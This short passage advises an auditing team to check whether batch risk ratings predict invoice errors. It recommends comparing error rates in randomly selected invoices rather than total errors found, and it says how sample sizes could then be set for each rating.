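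The team should find out whether the ratings predict errors before telling people to follow them. It can do this by comparing the share of randomly selected invoices that are wrong at each rating. Comparing total errors would be misleading, because reviewers who spend longer on a batch usually find more. If high-rated batches have higher error rates, software can set the sample size from the rating, so that a reviewer has to give a reason for checking less. If the error rates are about the same, the team should use the same sample size for every batch until it has better ratings.
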